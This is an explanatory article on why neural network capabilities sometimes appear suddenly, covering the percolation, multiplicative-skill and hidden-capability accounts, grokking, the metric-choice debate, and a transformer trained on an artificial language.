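# Toy models of sudden capability onset: percolation, composed concepts and hidden capabilities

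## What counts as a sudden capability, and why study it in small models?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs fit the task. Many abilities improve gradually with more training or in larger networks. Some stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply. Researchers have recently tried to reproduce these late, steep rises in very small networks, using data whose contents they know exactly, such as invented languages or simple drawn shapes.

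Sudden capabilities matter in practice because they are hard to forecast. Developers can predict a large model's average error quite well from smaller models. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that they can't predict individual capabilities that arrive abruptly this way. They add that nearly all the evidence for early-warning signs comes from researchers studying finished training runs, already knowing what had happened. This is also a problem for rules under which developers are expected to anticipate what a system will be able to do.

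A capability is something a model can do, as judged by a stated test. A model can have a capability without showing it in response to ordinary prompts, which matters for some of the experiments.

### Training in brief

At each training step, the computer feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs (the training loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces that error. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that came next. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The seed determines the parameters' random starting values, and two runs that differ only in seed can end differently.

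Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws on other positions through components called attention heads. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted images, and after training it can generate a new image from pure noise. A conditional diffusion model also receives a description of the desired image, such as a caption or a short code.

### Sudden along which axis?

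Onset can be sudden along three axes: training time, amount of data and model size.

To study sudden onset over training time, researchers compare successive checkpoints of a single run. A well-known case is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed A B the last time. At early checkpoints, the earlier occurrence doesn't improve the prediction. Barez and colleagues report that, in the models Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022, this ability formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

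To study the effect of model size, researchers compare finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters. The effect of the amount of data is harder to isolate in large models. Wei and colleagues did not plot it, because many model families use the same number of training examples at every size. Small experiments can draw new examples at every step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. This doesn't hold when a run repeats a fixed dataset, because extra steps add no new data.

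A jump during training is easy to confuse with a jump in model size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a point that depended on the seed. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models made it earlier on average. Size had changed when the jump came and how often it came before training stopped. Someone who looked only at finished models, with one seed per size, could easily have reported an ability that small models lack and large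 ones have.

The choice of random seed can also change how sudden a capability looks when scores are plotted against model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition and tested them on problems of a different length. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Depending on which seeds were chosen, scores rose with size either smoothly or abruptly.

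In the blog post *Defining emergence*, the machine-learning researcher Cho separates what the experimenter varies, what the experimenter measures, and the chance factors in between. Whether a rise looks sudden depends on how the experimenter chooses the first two, including their units. Cho therefore asks for more than one plot, because a strong claim should hold under reasonable changes of scale on both axes.

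*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Model size increases more than thirteenfold between the last two scores, and we can't tell from three points how steeply performance rose in that range. Wei and colleagues date the onset to 13 billion parameters, but someone looking for competent addition would date it to 175 billion. A usable definition of sudden onset has to be relative, describing a rise in measured performance that is steep compared with the long flat stretch before it.

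### What "emergence" has meant

Sudden capabilities are usually called emergent. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses that definition but notes the dispute over suddenness, in particular Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's claim in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric.

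The definition is simple to apply, but the threshold it identifies depends on which models are compared. Wei and colleagues note that better training data may lower the scale at which an ability appears. They also describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on this test, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the reason. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines emergence relative to a sequence of models, a test distribution and a metric, and does not treat the label as an explanation.

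Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, wanted a definition that points towards a cause. On theirs, a capability is emergent along some axis, such as data or parameters, when three conditions hold:

- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability;
- several tasks show such an improvement at the same time;
- the model acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and the improvement tracks the learning of that structure.

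If several tasks improve together, the model has probably just learned something they share. Syntax is one example, since every task that requires coherent sentences benefits from it. A jump on one isolated task would not count, however steep. Lubana and colleagues offer this as one possible definition and use the term "structure" informally.

They borrow the last condition from physics. When a substance changes phase, physicists follow the change with an order parameter, a number that measures how far some specific structure has formed. Take a gas that cools into a liquid and then freezes. Density jumps when the gas condenses, but in this idealised picture it stays the same when the liquid freezes, so it is no use for detecting ice. What changes on freezing is the arrangement. In a flat hexagonal crystal each particle has six neighbours, spaced 60 degrees apart. The bond-orientation parameter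 picks this up:

ψ₆ = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(6iθⱼ)

Here N is the number of neighbours and θⱼ is the direction from the particle to neighbour j. Multiplying the angles by six turns every 60-degree difference into a full circle, so in the crystal all the terms point the same way and ψ₆ has size 1. In the liquid the directions are irregular, and over many particles the terms cancel to roughly 0.

The counterpart for a neural network would be a test that measures the structure itself, such as the share of a model's sentences that follow the grammar of its training language. If that share rises shortly before scores on other tasks do, it can serve as a marker. Lubana and colleagues suggest that such a marker would help locate the jump in an independent training run.

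In the conference version, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write "discontinuous" instead of "nonlinear" and refer to regularities instead of structures. Neither adjective fits well, because nearly every learning curve is nonlinear and measurements taken at intervals cannot establish a true discontinuity.

A more basic complaint comes from complexity science, the field from which machine learning took the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires a new and shorter description of a system that still predicts what it does. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass and ignores the molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. They object that in the literature on language models, the word mostly means a sudden or surprising gain on a benchmark, or an ability that nobody trained for. They cite a survey of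 around 100 papers by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, in which most of the papers equate emergence with discontinuous appearance. The comparison to freezing is also weaker than it looks, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines a huge body of text with a huge number of interdependent parameters. A jump alone doesn't show emergence either, since a program that runs only once its last piece is in place also produces one.

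Much of this objection is about the word "emergence" and doesn't change how steep the curves are. But one part of it is substantive. A claim of emergence should identify a reorganisation inside the network, which outputs alone cannot establish. The third condition of Lubana and colleagues partly meets this requirement. Their main measures score the model's outputs, though they also report attention heads coming to reflect sentence structure as the model learns grammar. The term's double meaning has also caused confusion outside the research literature. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy centre, describes how this confusion has hampered discussions among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

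### Grokking

Grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has fitted its training set, is a different phenomenon that produces a similar-looking curve. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as a clock does at 12) and tested it on the rest. The model answered its training equations almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little success on the unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves moved closer together.

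Later work suggests that the effect depends more on particular conditions. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that even ridge regression, a classical method far simpler than a neural network, can fit its training data early, fail on new cases for a long time, and eventually succeed on them. They also proved that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that standard grokking has rarely appeared outside small algorithmic datasets.

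Lubana and colleagues train their model on fresh sentences at every step, so it has no fixed training set to fit. They argue that explanations of grokking that rely on perfect memorisation are unlikely to apply. Language models are in a similar position, because most of them pass over their data about once, according to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025).

This distinction is not sharp. A new sentence can repeat a pairing of entity and property from an earlier one, and Lubana and colleagues describe one of their transitions as a passage from memorising pairs to generalising beyond them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary text. It sorts grammatical test items by the model's exposure to related material, and finds that in models of 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy becomes high on the exposed items before it does on the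 others. The image experiments differ in that they train on a fixed set of pictures, but their test requires combinations of attributes that never appear in that set.

### What invented data buy, and what they cost

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) begins with a failure whose cause the researchers could not confirm. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, draws some creatures in colours they never have, but when the researchers asked for an oddly coloured panda, it changed the lighting or the background instead. Its training data probably contained no pandas in other colours. In the researchers' own experiment, every picture has a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small), which makes eight combinations. They choose which combinations the model sees and how often, so they know what it was trained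 on, and then ask for one it has never seen.

Knowing the structure of a task also lets researchers intervene in ways that natural text does not allow. Baherwani and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern to compare with a model's. So they built a task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits, chosen in advance. As a small transformer learned the task, its loss alternated between long plateaus and sharp drops. Because the researchers knew the correct pattern, they could add it to the model's attention scores, and the model then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This is good evidence that the model had been slow to learn this task because it had to find the pattern first.

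Findings from small models may not apply to large ones. Okawa and colleagues compare their method to the use of mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, and say that its results do not transfer directly to large models, just as a mechanism found in an animal is not ready for use in medicine. They intend the method to supply hypotheses to test elsewhere. The comparison may overstate how relevant toy models are. Mice resemble humans through common descent, and nobody designed the mouse brain to illustrate a theory of the human one. The people who design a toy dataset choose its structure, and they often also propose the theory it illustrates. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue more generally that explaining an edge case is of little use if the explanation fits only that case, but can be very useful if it sharpens a broader theory. Lubana and colleagues, who used an artificial language, left the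 corresponding test on real language models to future work.

Researchers studying toy models have proposed three explanations for sudden onset. In the percolation account, the cause is in the data. As examples accumulate, the links between items that go together join scattered clusters into one connected whole, and the model can then infer pairings it has never seen. In the multiplicative learning account, a task requires several skills and success at it is the product of success at each, so the score stays low until the model learns the slowest skill. In the hidden-capability account, the capability forms inside the model before ordinary prompts can bring it out. These accounts are compatible, and more than one could help explain the same flat stretch of a learning curve.

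## Can needing several skills at once make a capability appear suddenly?

Okawa and colleagues proposed the multiplicative account of sudden onset based on their experiments with drawn shapes. Their diffusion model learned to draw small red triangles and large blue triangles well before it could draw small blue ones. They explain the lag by noting that a picture counts as right only if its shape, colour and size are all right, so the chance of a correct picture is found by multiplying the accuracies for each.

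### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

The training set held 5,000 pictures, each 28 pixels square, with one shape on a blank background. The model received three binary digits with each picture, for shape, colour and size. Okawa and colleagues used these instead of the captions a commercial image generator would receive, because a text model that confused "blue" with "triangle" would have spoiled the test.

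The eight possible combinations form a concept graph, in which each combination is a node and a link joins two nodes that differ in exactly one attribute. With three two-valued attributes, the graph is a cube. The concept distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ. The model trained on four corners of the cube: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. (The paper's text labels two of these inconsistently, but its later experiments make the intended reading clear.) Three of the unseen combinations are at distance 1 from the nearest training example, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, is at distance 2.

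To score the model, the researchers generated 50 pictures of each combination after every epoch, which is one pass through the training pictures. Three simple classifiers, called linear probes, judged the shape, colour and size. On held-out pictures from the original set, the probes made no mistakes. The accuracy for a combination is the average, over the generated pictures, of

(shape right) × (colour right) × (size right)

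where each factor is 1 or 0. A model that picked every attribute at random would score one in eight.

The model produced rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but its pictures were mostly red until about the tenth, whatever the request. Around epoch 20 it began to produce blue for the combinations at distance 1, and it did not produce a small blue triangle until around epoch 40. When the researchers added a fourth attribute, a black or white background, the model again learned the unseen combinations in order of distance.

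Okawa and colleagues then scored the small blue triangle in two ways. The average of the three separate scores climbed smoothly, while their product stayed low and then rose sharply. The probes show that the product stayed low because colour was poor until late in training, even though shape and size were already good.

That detail also weakens the explanation. If shape and size are right nearly every time, the product nearly equals the colour score, so its late, steep rise is just the rise in colour. The average looks smooth because colour makes up only a third of it. Multiplication explains why a model with two attributes out of three can score close to zero, but not why the colour score rose late and steeply. Rarity doesn't obviously explain it either, since blue, small and triangular each occur in one of the four training combinations. Later work points to the concept signal, which is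 how much the pictures change when one attribute changes.

Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The results partly replicated the earlier ones. Accuracy generally rose at distance 1 before distance 2, but one combination at distance 1 improved before the training combinations did, which they attribute to the surplus of women in the data. Some combinations didn't reach 100%, which they attribute to limited training time. Classifier errors may also have lowered the scores. The classifiers were right 96%, 86% and 95% of the time on real photographs, which multiplies to 78%, so measured accuracy could have been well below 100% even if every generated picture was correct.

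Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples of a single training combination from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colour from about ten large blue circles, but it learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a distinct and higher threshold. They suggest that developers who want to keep a harmful concept out of a model might not need to remove every example of it. Experiments on coloured shapes are weak evidence for this, especially as the threshold differed so much between two attributes of the same pictures.

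### How much does a product delay and steepen the rise?

To show how composition could produce a jump, Okawa and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which learning a skill is like tossing a biased coin until it lands heads. At every training step the network has probability p of acquiring a given simple skill, and it never loses a skill it has acquired. The chance of missing the skill t times in a row is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the chance of having it by step t is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. If a composite skill needs n simple ones and these arrive independently, the chances multiply:

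P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

To find the critical time t\*, at which P first reaches some threshold P\*, take the nth root of both sides, isolate (1 − p)ᵗ and take logarithms:

t\* = log(1 − P\*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step.

If p is 0.01, a single skill reaches 90% at step 230, a composite of four skills at step 364 and a composite of sixteen at step 501. The composite of sixteen takes little more than twice as long as the single skill because t\* grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a model trained for long enough will undergo an "explosion of capabilities", since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the time needed to master them.

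They also describe the curves as much sharper for larger n. They don't say how long the rise lasts, but solving the formula for 10% as well as 90% gives its length. The figures below come from that calculation, again with p = 0.01, and not from the paper.

| Skills needed (n) | Step at which P reaches 10% | Step at which P reaches 90% | Length of the rise in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 230 | 219 |
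| 4 | 83 | 364 | 281 |
| 16 | 200 | 501 | 301 |
| 50 | 309 | 614 | 305 |

The rise takes more steps as skills are added. It steepens only relative to the time already elapsed. A single skill takes about 21 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10%, while a composite of sixteen takes 2.5 times as long. The composite's curve therefore looks much sharper on a logarithmic time axis, but on an ordinary axis it rises later and slightly more slowly. With still more skills, the length of the rise levels off at about 307 steps, and each doubling of n delays the rise by about 69 steps. The flat stretch lasts as long as the rise only once there are roughly fifty skills, and a flat stretch ten times as long as the rise would take more than fifty trillion skills. A different small value of p would lengthen or shorten all these times but hardly change their ratios.

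So independent skills of equal difficulty produce a delay and only mild suddenness. Skills of unequal difficulty explain suddenness even less well. If one skill is much slower to learn than the rest, P soon follows that skill's curve alone, 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, which has no flat start.

What the coin model can explain also depends on what P describes. If P is the share of runs that have succeeded by step t, its curve is smooth even though learning within each run is sudden. Each coin lands heads at a definite moment, so every simple skill and the composite skill appear in a single step. The model then assumes that simple skills are learned suddenly and cannot explain why. If 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ is instead a graded score that improves bit by bit within one run, the table describes the learning curve itself, which isn't very abrupt.

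### Independent parts, permanent parts, sufficient parts

Okawa and colleagues acknowledge two assumptions, that the simple skills arrive independently and that the model never forgets them. Their results give reason to doubt both. "Make it blue" started working at distance 1 around epoch 20 and at distance 2 around epoch 40, so whether the model could change the colour depended on what else the prompt asked for. If "make it blue" were one skill that switched on once, it should have started working for every shape and size at about the same time.

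The dependence was stronger in an experiment designed to mislead the model. The only small shape in its training set was a blue triangle, and when asked for small circles it drew small triangles. It had not learned size and shape as separate concepts. Further training on small circles did not fix this, and it caused the model to make mistakes on colours and shapes that it had previously got right.

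Skill at unseen combinations can also fall during an ordinary training run, without a deliberate change of training data. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) replaces the pictures with an abstract task that keeps only their structure, and analyses mathematically how a network learns it. The theory predicts that the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training. The paper also reports the corresponding rise and fall of accuracy in diffusion models that take text prompts. A formula that multiplies skill levels together cannot produce this drop in accuracy if each skill only improves.

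The formula also makes a third assumption, that a model with all the parts can automatically put them together. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, tested this with transformers that apply functions to short strings. Each string has six symbols from an alphabet of ten, and each function swaps every symbol for another according to a fixed one-to-one table. A prompt lists five functions to apply in order. Each position has its own four functions plus the option of doing nothing, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences.

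Some models were trained only on prompts in which at most one position had any effect. They practised every function separately but still failed to chain them, so multiplying their success rates on single functions would have badly mispredicted their success on chains. Other models were also trained on between 30 and 100 sequences that included real chains, and they went on to handle all 3,125 sequences almost perfectly. The network therefore had to learn to combine skills as well, but needed only a small number of examples to do so. LSTMs, an older type of network, did not learn this from the same data.

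All of this success depended on letting the model write down the string after every function. When it had to give the final answer directly, it failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the transformer having to produce a direct answer in one pass through its layers. If it applies function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can do F and then G but not necessarily G and then F, so it may need copies of each function at several depths. Writing out the intermediate strings gives it a new pass for each step.

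Direct answers did work in one case, when one function changed the symbols and the other changed their positions. There, 250 of the 625 possible pairs were enough for the model to generalise to the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this is because the two operations act on separate features of the string. If they are right, the shape experiments were a favourable case for composition, since shape, colour and size are also fairly separate features of a picture.

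Models did not always learn simple skills first. Those trained on the single functions plus a few chains learned short chains before long ones. Those trained on 25 random chains did better on long chains than on short ones, and those trained on 50 random chains showed no clear order. Short chains leave several positions idle, which random chains seldom do, so short chains were probably the less familiar kind of prompt. What counts as a simple part therefore depends on the training data and cannot be determined from the task's definition.

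### The same algebra, used to deny the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula in the same year and drew the opposite moral. They begin with a test loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α with c positive and α negative. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability is therefore

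q(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a benchmark gives credit only if all K tokens of an answer are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy is approximately q(N)ᴷ.

If an answer has five tokens and all of them must be right, three models of increasing size that get each token right independently with probability 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 have accuracies of 8%, 33% and 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25, with no sign of a threshold. A small test set makes the rise in accuracy look more sudden, because a model whose true accuracy is one in a thousand will most likely score zero on a hundred questions.

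If q(N) is replaced by 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ and K by n, this becomes the formula of Okawa and colleagues, who cite the work of Schaeffer and colleagues as making a similar claim. Schaeffer and colleagues multiply over tokens and follow model size, while Okawa and colleagues multiply over skills and follow training time. They also interpret the curves differently. Schaeffer and colleagues regard the jump in the product as a mirage, but Okawa and colleagues call the smoothness of the average deceptive. They could agree on how every part improves and still disagree about which score represents the capability.

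Schaeffer and colleagues tested their version on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also reviewed the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full marks if the model rates the right option highest. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below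 a cut-off.

Their argument also assumes independence, which they concede in a footnote is false. If the digits of a sum tend to be right or wrong together, exact-match accuracy will be higher than q(N)ᴷ. If the digits are always either all right or all wrong, it equals q(N) and the metric introduces no distortion. In the GPT-3 data, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, so the approximation seems tolerable for arithmetic.

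### Which score should count?

One reply is that some tasks really are all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues give the example of unscrambling a word, for which they consider exact match the only sensible metric. Similarly, a small red triangle is no use to someone who needs a small blue one, even though two of its three attributes are correct.

Lubana and colleagues object that a smooth metric may be smooth only because it ignores the structure of the task. Suppose a model has to add 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance treats them as equally good, although one is off by 1 and the other by 10. This is a fair criticism of token edit distance, but it doesn't show that addition is all-or-nothing. The natural fix is to measure the numerical error, which is also a graded score. To defend the jump, one would have to show that it still appears under a graded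 metric that suits the task.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that the plot meant to show smooth accuracy has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a climb from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. It also argues that the BIG-Bench test is too strict. The test divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring model sizes and requires a score above 100, so four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fail with a score of 8.5. This is a good objection to the automatic count, but it does not apply to the 92% figure, which comes from labels that people assigned by hand.

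### When the parts jump as well

The metric argument depends on q(N) being smooth, so the most direct way to challenge it is to look for sharp changes in scores that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues did this early on for three BIG-Bench tasks, using BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with a reference answer and reward partial matches. The jumps remained. However, simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this evidence by showing that BLEU and one version of ROUGE respond sharply to small changes in the error rate per token.

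Multiple-choice tests allow a cleaner comparison. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored successive checkpoints on two large exam-style benchmarks, one in English and one in Chinese. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. However, the results are plotted against loss, which falls slowly late in training, so a bend that looks sharp may have taken many training steps.

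*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* offers stronger evidence because it compares many runs of the same size. In the addition experiments, the researchers replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the runs still split into a successful and an unsuccessful group. A smooth improvement in every run would not leave a gap between groups. The same happened with a real language model of half a billion parameters. The researchers reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further on news text, with exam questions making up 10% of the mixture. Some runs scored near zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and the split also appeared in the loss. The failing runs had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. Without that skill, a model's knowledge of the subject did not raise its score, as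 we would expect from the multiplicative account.

The share of successful runs, however, changed gradually with model size. This partly supports both camps, because each run either acquires the skill or fails to, but the chance of acquiring it changes smoothly. This pattern also resembles the coin model more than any smooth score does.

In the repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues, the model has to predict only one token, so there is no product over tokens. The token's probability still jumped. The jump came once two attention patterns had formed, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies the token to be repeated, and the task needs both. When the researchers inserted attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, the model recovered most of the missing performance, and it recovered more when they inserted more heads. So predicting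 even a single token can require several skills at once, and changing the metric won't make the resulting jump gradual. But the attention patterns themselves also formed abruptly, which multiplication again doesn't explain.

The recent evidence for real jumps is mixed. According to the survey, Sun and Wang (2025) studied 12 benchmarks and more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and found gradual, sometimes wavy trends with no sharp transition. Pooling that many models can blur jumps, since different model families would jump at different sizes. But the survey also reports that Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in validation loss, both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose.

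By November 2026, Barez and colleagues judged that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that it explains all of them, and their paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. They showed that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a jump, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. Their critics have shown that scores for single tokens and single runs sometimes jump too. For most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed, nobody has yet checked whether a change inside the model accompanies the jump.

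## What did transformers trained on an artificial language learn, and in what order?

Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with two kinds of rule. A grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints determine which properties and actions go with which things. The researchers tested the model on each kind of rule separately, and on tasks that might depend on both.

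### The language

The grammar is a list of rules for expanding symbols. The computer starts with a symbol for the whole sentence and keeps expanding until only parts of speech remain. Where a symbol has several possible expansions, the computer picks one at random with fixed probabilities.

| Symbol | Possible expansions, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| Sentence | subject phrase + verb phrase (1.0) |
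| Subject phrase | subject unit (0.8); subject phrase + conjunction + subject phrase (0.2) |
| Verb phrase | linking verb + descriptor unit (0.4); verb + preposition + object phrase (0.4); verb phrase + conjunction + verb phrase (0.2) |
| Object phrase | object unit (0.7); object unit + conjunction + object phrase (0.3) |
| Subject unit or object unit | adjective + noun (0.8); noun alone (0.2) |
| Descriptor unit | adjective + descriptor (0.8); descriptor alone (0.2) |

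A descriptor is a property word that follows a linking verb, like "tall" in "the man is tall". None of these rules produces an adverb, although the paper's sample sentences contain adverbs. The paper also lists a symbol that should sit just above the verb but never uses it, so a rule is probably missing from the paper. Anyone rebuilding the language should check the published code. Sentences average about ten tokens.

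The computer then replaces each part of speech with a word. There are 200 verbs, 20 adjectives, 20 adverbs, 3 prepositions, 2 linking verbs and 2 conjunctions, plus the entities (subjects and objects) and their descriptive properties. If the sentence has a verb, the computer chooses the verb first, then picks subjects and objects that the verb allows. Lubana and colleagues call these limits relative constraints. In English, one such constraint would rule out the sentence "The telephone walks." If the sentence has a descriptor, the computer picks it from the properties linked to the entity (the descriptive constraint).

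In the base setting, 900 entities and 18,000 properties are divided equally among ten entity classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. An entity can be validly paired with any property in its class, which makes 1.62 million valid pairs. Training sentences use only a random 15% of these pairs, so each entity appears with about 270 of its 1,800 possible properties. The other 85% of valid pairs never occur, however long training lasts.

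The pairs that do occur form a structure graph, with entities on one side and properties on the other. Two entities of the same class share about 40 linked properties on average, while entities of different classes share none. A model could infer the classes from this overlap.

### The tasks and the model

The model practises three tasks on sentences from the language. In free generation it writes a sentence from nothing, in unscrambling it reorders shuffled words, and in conditional generation it writes a sentence that contains given words. Words are just numbered labels. Here is one sentence in all three formats:

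| Task | Share of data | Input | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 80% | (empty) | eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496 |
| Unscrambling | 10% | has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5 | eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496 |
| Conditional generation | 10% | subj5 descriptor1496 | eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496 |

The label "eAdj" marks an adjective for an entity and "pAdj" one for a property.

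The transformer has two blocks, each with two attention heads, and represents each token with 128 numbers. It learns to predict the next token, using the Adam optimiser with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Each step uses 128 fresh sentences, so a full run of 100,000 steps covers 12.8 million sentences. The main results are averages over three seeds.

For free generation, a parser checks whether each sentence is grammatical, and type checks then test whether its entities, verbs and descriptors are allowed to appear together. Unscrambling gets one score for exact matches and another for the share of tokens in the right place. The score for conditional generation is the share of requested words that appear in the output.

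### Grammar, then verbs, then descriptors

The model began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. It was still poor at unscrambling and conditional generation, though the share of tokens it placed correctly when unscrambling began to rise as its grammar improved.

Around 1,000 steps, grammaticality reached its maximum for the first time, the relative type check rose from essentially zero to nearly perfect, and the loss on free generation dropped. Shortly afterwards, scores on unscrambling and conditional generation jumped. Most of this gain came from sentences built around a verb, for which the model did not need to know which descriptors belong to which entity. The descriptive type check stayed slightly above the 10% that guessing would give with ten classes.

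The third phase began on the order of 10,000 steps. The descriptive type check started to climb roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching 30 to 35%. Unscrambling and conditional generation began to improve again slightly later, and this time the gain in unscrambling came from descriptive sentences.

The rise in the relative check is clearly sudden, but the rise in the descriptive check looks sudden mainly because the plots have a logarithmic time axis. On an ordinary axis, growth proportional to the logarithm of time slows down. The flat stretch lasted about 9,000 steps, and the climb continued over tens of thousands. Lubana and colleagues describe this phase as a change of slope followed by sublinear growth. Loss on unscrambling and conditional generation also dropped, but by so little that a magnified plot was needed to show it.

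These step counts are approximate. In the appendix to their preprint, Lubana and colleagues say the model learned relative constraints at around 5,000 steps, not 1,000. They also say that attention heads came to reflect sentence structure during the first phase, but they recorded attention only every 1,000 steps, so they can't have observed the heads at step 100.

### Could a model that only memorised do as well?

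Lubana and colleagues argue that the model had begun to infer which entities and properties belong together, beyond the pairs in its training data. They estimate that a model relying on memory alone would pass the descriptive check about 15% of the time, and at most 20%. The trained model passed 30 to 35% of the time.

Their estimate comes from a formula for the best accuracy of a memorising model. With "min" in place of the printed "max", it reads:

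accuracy = 0.1 + f × min(1, 0.25·B·t·C / (E·K·R·f))

Here 0.1 is the score from guessing, and f is the share of valid pairs that ever appear, which is 0.15. B is the number of sentences per step, t is the number of steps, and 0.25 is the estimated share of sentences that are descriptive. C, E and K are the numbers of classes, entities and properties. R is the number of times a pair must appear for the model to memorize it, assumed to be at least four.

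By step 10,000 the model has been trained on 1.28 million sentences, of which 320,000 are descriptive by this estimate. Showing each of the 243,000 available pairs four times would take 972,000 descriptive sentences, so about a third of the memorising is done. A third of 0.15 is 0.05, and adding 0.1 gives the stated 15%.

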